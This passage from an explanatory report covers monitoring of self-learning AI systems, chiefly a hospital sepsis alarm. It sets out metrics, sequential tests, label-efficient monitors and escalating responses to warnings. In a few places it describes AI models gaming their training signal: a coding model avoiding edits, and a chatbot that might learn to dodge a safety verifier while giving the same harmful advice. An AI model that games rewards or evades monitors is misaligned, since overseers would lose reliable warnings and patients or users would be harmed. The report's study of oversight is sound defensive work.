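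| Missed cases | Sepsis patients with no alert before a doctor ordered antibiotics | 4 weeks | 5 per 1,000 patients | The safety officer suspends learning, and doctors review every missed case |
| False alarms | Alerts for patients without sepsis, per nurse shift | 1 week | 1 per shift | The safety officer checks missed cases before anyone raises the threshold |
| Delay | Share of all sepsis patients with an alert within two hours of the first sign | 4 weeks | At least 50% | A data scientist checks for late readings, then tests the previous version on the same patients |
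| Gap between groups | Difference between younger and older adults in the share of sepsis cases missed | 26 weeks | 10 percentage points | No update goes live until a doctor has reviewed the worse-off group's records |

The safety officer and a senior doctor can change these rules together, but the people who train the alarm cannot. Each change gets a date and a written reason. Staff also calculate the old metric alongside the new one for a few months, so that nobody can hide a bad trend by redefining the metric.

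Adding to these four metrics could be counterproductive. *Safety Performance Indicators*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on experience in the process industries and warns that indicators with no bearing on safety waste effort and distract from real hazards.

### Why the details matter

The false-alarm metric should count alerts rather than patients, because each alert interrupts a nurse's work. Suppose the alarm wrongly flags 60 patients in a week when nurses work 420 shifts, or one patient for every seven shifts. The alarm makes a new estimate every hour, so if each of these patients stays above the threshold for six hours, nurses hear 360 false alarms, or nearly one per shift.

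In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new Epic model silently during 31,951 hospital stays. Its measured performance depended heavily on how they assessed the predictions. When they counted each stay once, using its highest relevant score, there were 6 false alerts for every true one and the AUC was 0.86. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, there were 24 false alerts for every true one and the AUC was 0.62. They then simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, a common way to reduce the number of alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because early false alerts muted later ones that the patient needed. Hospitals therefore have to measure the model together with its muting rules.

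Average delay can also mislead, because it leaves out the cases the alarm misses. Suppose 20 patients develop sepsis and the alarm catches 16 of them, 12 after one hour and 4 after six. The average delay is 2.25 hours. If an update makes the alarm miss the four slow cases, the average falls to one hour, even though the alarm has become more dangerous. The share of all 20 patients who had an alert within two hours is 60% before and after the update, so this measure at least doesn't make the change look like an improvement.

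An alert's lead time also depends on the event it is measured against. At Oregon Health & Science University, Wong and colleagues found that the typical useful alert came 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but only 3.4 hours before clinicians did something that suggested they already suspected it.

The gap between groups is the hardest of the four to define. The figures that Tuttle and colleagues report for two age groups give these results:

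| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases missed | 65% | 33% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 hospital stays | 5 | 23 |
| False alarms per 100 stays without sepsis | 1 | 32 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The model looks worse for younger patients in the first row and for older patients in all the others. The hospital bases its metric on the first row because that row shows how likely the alarm is to help someone who is ill. A hospital more worried about unnecessary antibiotics might choose the third.

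Small groups also take a long time to measure. If younger adults account for 4 of the 20 sepsis cases a week and the alarm misses a fifth of cases in both age groups, the measured gap in miss rates after half a year could be off by about 9 percentage points in either direction. By then the alarm will have updated itself 26 times, so the figure is an average over 26 versions.

### Early signs

All four metrics depend on knowing who had sepsis, which may take days. Early signs are available sooner:

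- A near miss occurs when only the shield sounds, because the patient's blood pressure has dropped and the learned model has not reacted.
- An override occurs when a nurse dismisses an alert or a doctor treats a patient whom the alarm rated as safe.
- Uncertainty can be estimated from disagreement between models. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a monitor that compares a brain-scan model with five independent models and warns the radiologist when they disagree.
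- Unfamiliar inputs are readings unlike those the current version learned from. Their share might jump from 2% to 9% in the week the laboratory replaces an analyser.

Each of these measures can mislead. Overrides may fall because the alarm has improved or because nurses have stopped checking it. Five comparison models may all make the same mistake as the main one if they retrain on the same faulty records. An unfamiliar reading may be harmless.

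Staff therefore have to keep checking early signs against outcomes. If near misses stay at ten a week while missed cases double, near misses no longer give enough warning. Any update to the model can cause this, because it may change which patients the model overlooks.

Having no alerts at all needs checking too, since the data feed may have failed. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures in algorithms that learn online can spread quickly and silently. It recommends logging inputs, outputs, system states and errors with synchronised timestamps, so that people can work out whether the algorithm made decisions at the right times and from the right data.

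### Tying a measurement to a safety argument

Makers of automated vehicles have a more formal way to decide what to measure. UL 4600, a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument is a tree of claims. For the sepsis alarm, the top claim might be that patients are safer with the alarm than with hand scoring. Smaller claims would support it, such as that laboratory results reach the alarm within an hour and that nurses respond to alerts.

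A safety performance indicator (SPI) connects one of these claims to a measurement. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, requires an SPI to have a metric based on real measurements, a threshold, and a claim that is false if the metric crosses the threshold. The smoothness of a car's cornering is usually not an SPI, because no safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% rate of missing pedestrians is not an SPI either, until someone states how many misses the other sensors can make up for.

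If 8% of laboratory results arrive late and the threshold is 5%, the hospital knows that one of its assumptions is wrong, perhaps before any patient has suffered. But Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false even when its indicator is within its threshold. They propose further indicators to catch this, such as a count of accidents that happened without a warning from any lower-level indicator.

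Two of UL 4600's requirements suit self-learning systems particularly well. As Ratiu and colleagues explain, a manufacturer must link SPI data to the configuration that produced them, and must consider whether a software update calls for new SPIs. The standard also rules out relying only on indicators of past harm. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the response may be to lower the vehicles' speed, restrict where they drive or take the whole fleet off the road.

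The standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL, the organisation behind it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means. A company can therefore follow the standard carefully and still set a lenient threshold, so outsiders need to see the threshold as well as the result.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

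If doctors take up to two weeks to settle a diagnosis, a count made on Sunday will leave out some of that week's missed cases. The simplest remedy is to group patients by the week they were admitted and wait until nearly all the diagnoses are in, but by then the metric describes a version of the system that is two updates old.

Some outcomes never reach the records. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as cases, even though a missed-case metric is meant to count them. The alarm can make this problem worse through what statisticians call verification bias, because patients with no alert are less likely to have the test that would reveal the disease.

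Doctors can find some of these cases through a random audit, reading the full records of some patients each week for whom the alarm did not go off. If there are 924 such patients and 4 had sepsis, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including at least one of the four. The hospital can raise that chance by sampling more heavily where it expects mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 924 patients had estimates just below the threshold, and three of the four missed cases are among them. If doctors read 50 records from this group and 50 from the other 824, the chance of finding at least one missed case rises to 89%.

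To estimate the total, staff count each missed case in the first group twice and each one in the second about 16 times, because they read only a fraction of the records in each group. A single missed case found in the second group can therefore make the alarm look much worse than it is that week. At ten minutes a record, the audit takes about 17 hours of doctors' time every week. Reading records won't reveal sepsis if nobody did the relevant tests, so a thorough audit would have to test some apparently healthy patients.

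### Harms too rare to count

Koopman and Kane give the example of a vehicle maker whose safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. One incident doesn't prove the claim false, because it may be the one allowed, so the maker has to look at the whole fleet's history. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, covers 50 million kilometres a year. By the rule of three, it would need 300 million kilometres without an incident, or six years, to show that the rate is within the limit.

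Organisations can pool their data to shorten the wait. This works well for a locked model, but copies of a self-learning alarm diverge. A rate pooled from 20 hospitals is therefore an average across 20 different alarms, and one of them could be dangerous even if the average looks good.

Near misses can also be used to estimate how often the rare harm occurs. If there has been one death for every 50 near misses in the past, 100 near misses in a year suggest about two deaths. The estimate depends on that ratio, which an update may change. A third option is to keep a library of rare cases and run every new version on them. This is cheap and quick, and it would show whether an update had stopped the alarm from detecting an unusual form of sepsis. It can't show how staff would respond, or how the alarm would perform on kinds of cases missing from the library.

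### Outcomes that the alarm has altered

The feedback loop that corrupts the alarm's training data also corrupts the metrics, so a hospital that trusted them might rate the alarm lower for preventing sepsis. Wong and colleagues worried about a different distortion: alerts prompt orders that then count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. They found no significant difference in sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring, but they note that the problem has no standard solution.

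Looking only at patients whom staff did not treat early excludes outcomes that the alarm altered, but it can underestimate the risk because these patients may be mostly low-risk. Suppose 100 patients have a 30% risk of sepsis if untreated and another 100 have a 60% risk. Staff leave 50 patients in the first group untreated, of whom 15 develop sepsis, and 10 in the second, of whom 6 do. The rate among the untreated is 21 in 60, or 35%, but it would have been 45% across all 200 patients if staff had treated no one.

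The hospital can correct for this by weighting each patient by

w = 1 / (probability that staff leave such a patient untreated)

The weights are 2 in the first group and 10 in the second, which gives 15 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 90 cases among 200 patients, or 45%. But one more case in the second group would raise the estimate by 5 points. The weights grow as staff follow the alarm more closely, and the method stops working if staff treat every high-risk patient.

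*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) avoids the weights by checking each level of risk separately. In the example, 30% of the untreated patients in the first group and 60% in the second developed sepsis, as the alarm estimated. This works if, among patients with the same estimate, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. That is doubtful, because doctors also notice how a patient looks. But the method can still detect a change if the resulting bias stays constant over time. With a self-learning alarm, the bias may not stay constant, because staff may trust the alarm more or less after each update.

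The same researchers tried their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm about a locked version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate. Learning can therefore also remove a danger that monitoring finds.

### Handling some patients without the alarm

The most direct remedy is to care for a few randomly chosen patients without the alarm. Their outcomes show what happens when the alarm doesn't influence care. If the hospital did this for 5% of patients, the group would include about one sepsis case a week.

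The ethical objection is that these patients take on a risk for the benefit of others, usually without being able to consent. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of another sepsis alarm, TREWS, in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. If withholding the alarm raised mortality by as much, the hospital could expect one or two extra deaths a year among the group's 52 sepsis patients. The study was not randomised, so faster confirmation may not have caused the whole difference. Hospitals still take the risk seriously, and Wong and colleagues could not run both Epic models silently because the hospitals relied on them for care.

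A reasonable reply is that nobody knows whether this month's version helps patients, because the evidence came from earlier versions. If an update has made the alarm harmful, patients without it are better off. But this reply justifies a comparison only while there is real doubt, and it doesn't justify leaving anyone unprotected. The hospital could keep the shield on for everyone, have nurses score the comparison group by hand, and include only patients with estimates close to the threshold, where an alert is least certain to help. It could also compare the new version with the last approved one, so that every patient has an alarm. That would show which version is better, but not whether either is better than no alarm.

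Random assignment may not be necessary. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) used simulations to compare ways of monitoring a model that predicts hospital readmissions, some with randomly assigned treatment and some with ordinary records. Randomisation sped up detection of faults affecting treated patients but slowed detection of faults affecting untreated patients, because it left fewer patients untreated. A method that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. The best method that corrected for this effect checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients, and it worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised treatment. But using ordinary records assumes that they contain everything that influenced both treatment and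 outcome, which the hospital can't verify.

### What NIST found

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of these problems, NIST AI 800-4. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from both sources into six categories of monitoring, to which the right-hand column adds examples from the sepsis alarm:

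| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the alarm still catch sepsis? |
| Operational | Do readings and alerts arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Do nurses understand the alerts? |
| Security | Could someone tamper with the records it learns from? |
| Compliance | Does the hospital follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are patients in general better off? |

The main gap across all six was a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." How often to monitor was also unsettled, and another comment was, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, reliable records of correct answers, and a plan for what to do once they detected something odd. Rao and colleagues found too little research on how people and AI systems change each other's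 behaviour over time, and poor arrangements for sharing incident reports.

This catalogue of what practitioners find difficult focuses on generative AI and doesn't test methods or recommend limits. But it shows that the hospital can't simply adopt a standard set of metrics and will have to justify its own.

### Keeping the metric away from the learner

Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the hospital rewarded the alarm for warning about sepsis patients within two hours, the alarm could score perfectly by sounding for everyone on admission. A penalty for each false alarm would prevent that, but the alarm could still learn to exploit a weakness in the combined score. Cursor's team was tracking the total number of edits, which was not itself the reward, and so caught its coding model avoiding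 edits. If the model had been rewarded for that total, it could have made pointless edits, and the total would have looked normal.

The hospital also needs to separate its data, because the method of watching untreated patients that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2022 requires it never to use the same patient for both monitoring and updating. If the hospital reserved one patient in five for monitoring, the alarm would learn from 16 sepsis cases a week instead of 20, and the monitor would have only 4.

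Even then, the metric can influence learning through the staff. If they keep versions that score well on missed cases and roll back the others, they also select for versions that score well because of flaws in the count. The hospital could guard against this by having doctors outside the team run the random audit, and by not using the audit's results to choose between versions. If the weekly count of missed cases keeps falling while the audit finds as many as before, the newer versions are probably lowering the count without detecting sepsis any better.

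## How can a real rise in risk be told from chance?

Counts of harm rise and fall even when the underlying risk has not changed. Suppose the hospital tightens its limit so that the alarm may miss at most 10% of sepsis cases, or 2 of the 20 in a typical week. One week it misses 5. If its true miss rate is still 10%, it will miss 5 or more by chance in about 4.3% of such weeks. The result is significant by the usual 5% standard, and a safety officer who looked only once would have a fair reason to act on it.

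But the safety officer looks every week, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is 90%. Daily checks make this worse, because a test with a 5% error rate, run every day on new cases, gives a false warning about once every 20 days.

Testing all the cases so far, instead of each day's separately, delays false warnings but doesn't prevent them. An ordinary test gives a warning when the observed rate is more than about 1.6 standard errors above the limit (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation). The standard error shrinks as cases accumulate, but the observed rate keeps fluctuating by chance, and its distance from the true rate eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap: anyone who endlessly repeats a test designed for a fixed number of cases will eventually get a false warning about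 a stable model.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false warnings of change in a system where one language model judges another's answers. A rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, gave false warnings on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test built for repeated checking gave false warnings on 3%, and it still detected 97% of the real changes in the first dataset.

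Making each test stricter than the last, as the shrinking error budget does for update checks, controls false warnings. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that it also wastes evidence, because it ignores how closely the tests are related. Each day's test uses mostly the same data as the previous day's.

### A score that staff can check at any time

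A better method is to keep a running score that starts at 1. The hospital multiplies the score by 1.5 each time the alarm misses a sepsis case and by 0.944 each time it catches one. If the score ever reaches 20, the safety officer gets a warning.

The multipliers come from comparing the tolerated miss rate of 10% with a rate the hospital fears, here 15%. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 15% as at 10% (0.15/0.10), and a catch is 0.944 times as likely (0.85/0.90). If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

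0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1

so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching £20, and the chance of ever getting there is P. The average holding is then at least 20P, but in a fair game it can't exceed the £1 at the start. P is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. Nothing in this argument depends on how often anyone looks, so the hospital can check the score after every case for years and still have at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false warning.

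If the true miss rate is 15%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.15 × ln(1.5) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.0122

per case. It has to reach ln(20), which is about 3.0, and 3.0/0.0122 is about 245 sepsis cases. At 20 cases a week, that takes 12 weeks. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| True miss rate | Sepsis cases before a warning | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | The score tends to fall, so probably no warning | – |
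| 15% | 245 | 12 |
| 20% | 85 | 4 |
| 30% | 37 | 2 |

These figures are averages, and they are slightly low because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Large rises show up quickly, but small ones may never do so, since this score grows only if the alarm misses more than about 12.4% of cases. The hospital can cover a wider range of rises by keeping several scores with different feared rates and watching their average, which has the same 5% guarantee.

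### Harmful and harmless changes

A monitor can also give too many warnings because it looks for any change at all. Flu season alters the mix of patients on the ward, but the sepsis alarm may handle the new mix as well as the old one. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning should depend on harm. They compare the running risk, averaged over all cases so far, with the system's risk in a reference test before release. The monitor gives a warning when

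L(t) > U + ε

Here L(t) is a lower confidence bound on the running risk after t cases, valid at every t. U is an upper confidence bound on the reference risk, and ε is the increase people will tolerate. The chance of ever giving a false warning is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates. This holds however the mix of cases drifts, as long as the cases are independent and the loss has a maximum.

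A larger reference test lets the monitor warn of smaller rises in risk. If the alarm missed 10 of 100 sepsis cases in that test, U is about 17.6%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor can't give a warning until it has strong evidence of a miss rate above 22.6%. With 100 misses among 1,000 cases, that threshold falls to about 17%, but a hospital with 20 cases a week needs almost a year to collect 1,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow U + ε to be replaced by a fixed limit that needs no reference test, like the 10% in the score above.

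They tested the rule on a network that reads handwritten digits, using a tolerance of 10 points and images distorted in several ways. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, though it arguably looks like the mildest distortion. In another test, on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Both results would have been hard to guess from the images, which is a good reason to measure errors directly.

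Monitors that track only a model's inputs can raise false alarms and miss real declines in performance. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), such monitors gave scattered warnings before anything had changed, then no reliable signal while the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector that tracked true outcomes gave no warning during the 20-step simulation when those outcomes were delayed by 18 steps, which is unsurprising because almost none of them had arrived.

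*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones differently. Its monitor for credit-risk models takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether they fell on the loans that the model had rated as riskier. A recession that raises defaults across all loans doesn't trigger it. This approach suits a lender who mainly needs to rank borrowers, but it would be a poor choice as the hospital's only monitor, because an alarm that halved every patient's estimated risk would still rank patients correctly while missing many more cases.

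### When updates outrun the evidence

The score's guarantee still holds when the version changes. As long as the version in use misses no more than 10% of cases, the average multiplier is at most 1, even if that version differs from last week's or has learned from earlier patients. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule in a similar way, replacing the risk of one model with the average risk of a sequence of versions, each measured on the cases it handled.

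The effect on detection is far worse. It takes 12 weeks for a 15% miss rate to trigger a warning, and by then the alarm has changed itself 12 times. The 245 cases are good evidence about all the versions together but weak evidence about any single version.

Good versions can also mask a bad one. Suppose ten versions in a row each miss only 5% of cases. The score roughly halves each week and ends up near 0.001. If the next version misses 30% and stays in service, a warning takes about six weeks instead of two, because the score has to rise from such a low value. If that version lasts only a week, it will probably trigger no warning. The average miss rate over the 11 weeks is 7.3%, so a monitor of the running risk would be correct not to raise one. But the bad version missed about six patients in a week when the hospital would tolerate two.

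The standard fix, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe, is to start a new score at regular intervals while the old ones continue, and to warn when any of them reaches the threshold. Good weeks in the past then no longer offset a bad one now, but the guarantee against false warnings is weaker. If the hospital starts a score every week with a threshold of 20, the first false warning comes after at least 20 weeks on average, whereas a single score had a 95% chance of never giving one. Raising the threshold to 200 increases the average to at least 200 weeks, but detecting a 15% miss rate then takes about 22 weeks.

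The hospital could instead judge each version only on its own cases, or update less often. The options compare as follows:

| Approach | A version that misses 30% | A lasting rise to 15% | False warnings if every version misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates, one pooled score | Usually gone before a warning | About 12 weeks | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
| Weekly updates, a new score for each version | 11% chance of a warning in its only week | Almost never detected | Almost none |
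| Weekly updates, a warning at 5 misses in a week | 76% chance of a warning in its only week | About 6 weeks | About two a year |
| Updates every 13 weeks, a new score for each version | About 2 weeks | About 12 weeks, shortly before the next update | At most one every five years on average |

With weekly updates, the hospital has to accept either frequent false warnings or a good chance of missing a bad version. Updating every 13 weeks mostly avoids this trade-off, but the alarm then adapts slowly to changes such as the laboratory replacing an analyser. The hospital could allow an emergency update after such changes and start a new test from that update.

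More cases per week would also help. If 12 hospitals used the same version, together they would see about 240 sepsis cases a week, nearly enough to detect a 15% miss rate before the next update. But the alarms could no longer adapt to each hospital's patients separately, and a bad version would reach 12 times as many people.

None of these tests corrects for the feedback loop. Suppose 20 patients a week would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the alarm catches 18 and misses 2, a miss rate of 10%. If early treatment prevents sepsis in a third of those 18, the records show 2 misses among 14 cases, or 14%. The score then tends to rise, and after about 24 weeks it triggers a warning even though the alarm has stayed within its limit throughout. The test correctly detects that the recorded rate is above 10%, but treatment has inflated that rate. The hospital has to correct for treatment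 before it calculates the score, and any error in that correction weakens the guarantee.

### Monitoring without true outcomes

Schirmer and colleagues designed their 2025 monitor for image classifiers that adapt to each new batch of images without receiving the right answers. Since nobody can count the errors directly, the monitor flags cases where the model is uncertain and uses them to calculate a minimum error rate.

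Suppose that in a reference test with known answers, the model was uncertain but right in 6% of cases. If the monitor now flags 25% of cases, at least

25% − 6% = 19%

of the model's answers are wrong, before allowing for chance. This depends on one assumption. Correct answers that the monitor flags must now be no more common than in the reference test, apart from an allowance equal to the share of errors that it currently fails to flag.

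The assumption mostly held in the researchers' tests. The monitor gave no warning when accuracy remained acceptable, and it gave one within 25 steps under strong image noise. The researchers also deliberately made one model learn too fast, until it put every image in the same class. The monitor detected the failure soon afterwards, which is encouraging because the monitor was relying on the broken model's own uncertainty.

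Self-learning complicates that signal, however, because one of the learning methods Schirmer and colleagues tested trains the model to be more certain, so its uncertainty falls whether or not its answers improve. The monitor therefore resets its uncertainty threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled images from before release. For methods that adapt only the model's last layer, uncertainty failed as a signal even under severe noise, and they had to use a different one. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption without true labels, and that the delay may be too long where late detection is harmful.

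The worst case for the sepsis alarm is probably a version that has learned from faulty records and makes wrong predictions with high confidence. The monitor would flag few cases, and the minimum error rate it calculates would be correct but far too low to be useful.

### Adding machine-made labels to a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take a middle course. People check a few cases, another model labels many more, and the checked cases show how far the machine-made labels are off. At each step the estimate is

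risk = ηA + (B − ηC)

A is the system's average loss on the unchecked cases, measured against the machine-made labels. B and C are both its average loss on the checked cases, with B using the true labels and C using the machine-made ones. The weight η (eta) sets how much the estimate relies on the machine-made labels.

Suppose a language model reads 1,500 patient records and judges that the sepsis alarm was wrong in 8% of them. Doctors read another 100 records, chosen at random, and find 10 errors. The language model finds only 7 errors in those 100. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is

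8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%

A biased labelling model doesn't bias this estimate, because the doctors' records reveal the bias. If its labels are informative, the estimate also varies less than one based on 100 records alone, so the lower confidence bound reaches the limit sooner. Poor labels can cause a longer delay, because combining the three terms widens the range of values the bound has to allow for. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing η from earlier data at each step.

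In the main experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In one, images became increasingly noisy. In the other, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it.

| | Risk passed the limit | Warning with machine-made labels | Warning with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

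Machine-made labels cut the delay by 20% for images and 12% for the language model. A version of Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor gave no warning in the image experiment. On the language task, the average warning came at about step 509 with the weakest labelling model and about step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, which was still 170 steps after the risk passed the limit. The monitors were allowed a 25% chance of a false warning, so a hospital that insisted on 5% would wait longer.

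The guarantee requires some true labels at every step, drawn from the same population as the unlabelled cases. If doctors checked only the records with quick, easy diagnoses, the correction would be wrong for the rest. Because the method uses the doctors' labels to correct the machine, it also can't remove errors caused by sepsis that doctors overlook or by outcomes that the alarm's own alerts have changed.

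*Who Drifted* raises the further problem that the judge may change while the system stays the same. Prediction-powered monitoring has an advantage here because new true labels keep correcting the machine-made ones. If the judge gets worse, detection slows but the guarantee still holds.

Zhang and colleagues leave combining their method with self-adapting models to future work. The mathematics should also hold for these models if each version depends only on earlier cases, because the estimate for each step would still be right on average. The result would then apply to the average risk of all the versions, so good versions could still hide a bad one.

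### Stopping a language model in mid-answer

For a chatbot, a warning may have to come within seconds. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that works while a language model is still writing. At every step a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the answer is safe. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor gives a warning, which can stop the answer, call a stronger verifier or send the case to a person.

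The threshold comes from conversations that already have safety labels. If ε is the acceptable share of false warnings and n is the number of safe conversations in the set, the monitor uses the highest threshold for which

(safe conversations flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe conversations and ε = 5%, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them.

This guarantee is weaker than the 5% guarantee for the sepsis score, because it covers each conversation separately. A service with a million safe conversations a day could give 50,000 false warnings daily and still be within its limit.

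On mathematics problems, the single threshold detected wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than two more complicated sequential tests. One of those tests caught the most errors at strict settings, but it exceeded its false-warning limit on one of the two models.

Detection depended more on the verifier than on the statistics. A verifier trained on the particular dataset caught nearly all harmful answers. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model, caught fewer than 80% in conversations where testers tried to provoke them. For the mathematics problems, the researchers also replaced the verifier with the writing model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false-warning rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%.

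Schirmer and colleagues assume that the labelled conversations come from the same distribution as those the system has in use. A self-learning system breaks this assumption whenever an update changes how it writes, so the operator needs newly labelled conversations and a new threshold for each version. At Cursor's fastest pace, that would mean every five hours. Reward hacking is also a risk. If users rate interrupted answers poorly and the system learns from those ratings, it may learn to avoid phrases that trigger the verifier while giving the same harmful advice.

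### Estimating where the risk comes from

The monitors described so far can show that risk has risen, but they don't identify the cause. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that divides the risk among three sources: the system's data, hardware and models. The monitor predicts what the system will do next, measures how far the actual behaviour departs from the prediction, and updates a risk estimate for each source. It learns to connect behaviour with causes from a database of earlier incidents, tests and audits. When the estimate for a source passes its limit, the monitor can change that part of the system.

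Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with invented numbers for an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. In normal operation, 96% of its answers are cautious. Asked about using two medicines together, it replies confidently that no special review is needed. CENTRY gave such an answer a probability of 4%, so its "surprise" is

−ln(0.04) = 3.22

which is above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. CENTRY then rates the probability of raised risk at 97.7% for the data, 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. A data rating above 90% calls for the strongest response. CENTRY switches off a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It forecasts that the data rating will then fall to about 2%.

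Nobody has yet tested the framework experimentally, as Banerjee and Raju say, and its guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The theorem that limits the delay in detecting a change assumes that the monitor uses the correct new value from the moment the change begins. In practice, finding that value is a large part of the monitor's task. The theorem on false warnings limits how often they occur in the long run under stable conditions, but not the chance of ever having one.

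Self-learning can break Banerjee and Raju's assumption that the risk from each source changes slowly compared with the system's everyday behaviour. The sepsis alarm's model, for example, changes overnight every Sunday. Learning also spreads faults from one source to another. Once the alarm has trained on faulty records, the fault is in its weights as well as its data, so cutting off the records will not remove it. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not identify a unique source. The three categories don't list memory or tools separately, although people can add categories to the framework.

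If the hospital has saved its old versions, it can get a cruder answer without CENTRY. Staff run last month's version on the patients the current version missed and on a sample of those it caught. If the old version does just as badly overall, the patients or the readings have probably changed. If it does clearly better, the updates are the more likely cause. Staff need the sample of caught patients because any two versions miss somewhat different people, so a comparison on the current version's misses alone would favour the old one.

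### What should follow a warning

A warning from the pooled score is evidence that at least one version exceeded the limit. That version may no longer be in use, so staff need to count the misses for each version separately. Farran's monitor, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities still match what happens, also estimates when a change began, which could narrow the search to a few updates. The monitor took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the range of inputs, so it could be slow to detect a fault confined to one group of patients.

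The response can grow with the evidence, because the gambler's argument applies at every level of the score:

| Score | Chance of ever reaching it if every version is within the limit | Average time at a 15% miss rate | Average time at a 30% miss rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At most 20% | 7 weeks | 1 week | Doctors review the missed cases |
| 20 | At most 5% | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | The safety officer suspends learning, and staff test saved versions |
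| 100 | At most 1% | 19 weeks | 3 weeks | The ward switches to hand scoring if no saved version passes |

The shield stays on at every level. If the doctors' review finds an obvious fault, nobody should wait for the score to reach the next level.

Podkopaev and Ramdas, and Zhang and colleagues, mostly envisage retraining as the response to a warning. That makes sense for a locked model that has become outdated, but the sepsis alarm's weekly retraining may have caused the fault. Suspending learning first also temporarily resolves the conflict between updating and detection, since every new case is then evidence about the same version.

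*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* gives some support to having more than one response available. In one data stream, a policy that could also alert people or roll back retrained 60 times before the first planned change, over 30 runs, while a policy with only two responses retrained 510 times. Some of those retrainings may have been justified, because the stream also drifted by itself. Getting true outcomes sooner improved the results on some streams but made them much worse on another.

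If the investigation finds no fault, staff can restart the score at 1, which allows a new chance of up to 5% of a false warning. They should record every restart, because after ten of them the total chance of at least one false warning could be as high as 40%, and staff couldn't see this from a log that shows only the current score.

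## How well do people oversee AI systems, and what helps them?

Most of the safeguards described so far rely partly on people. Nurses decide whether to act on an alert, doctors review missed cases, and the safety officer decides when to suspend learning. How much protection these people add depends on whether they notice when the system is wrong and can do something about it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

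*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The 2025 Dagstuhl seminar adopted the same four. The last column gives examples from the sepsis alarm.

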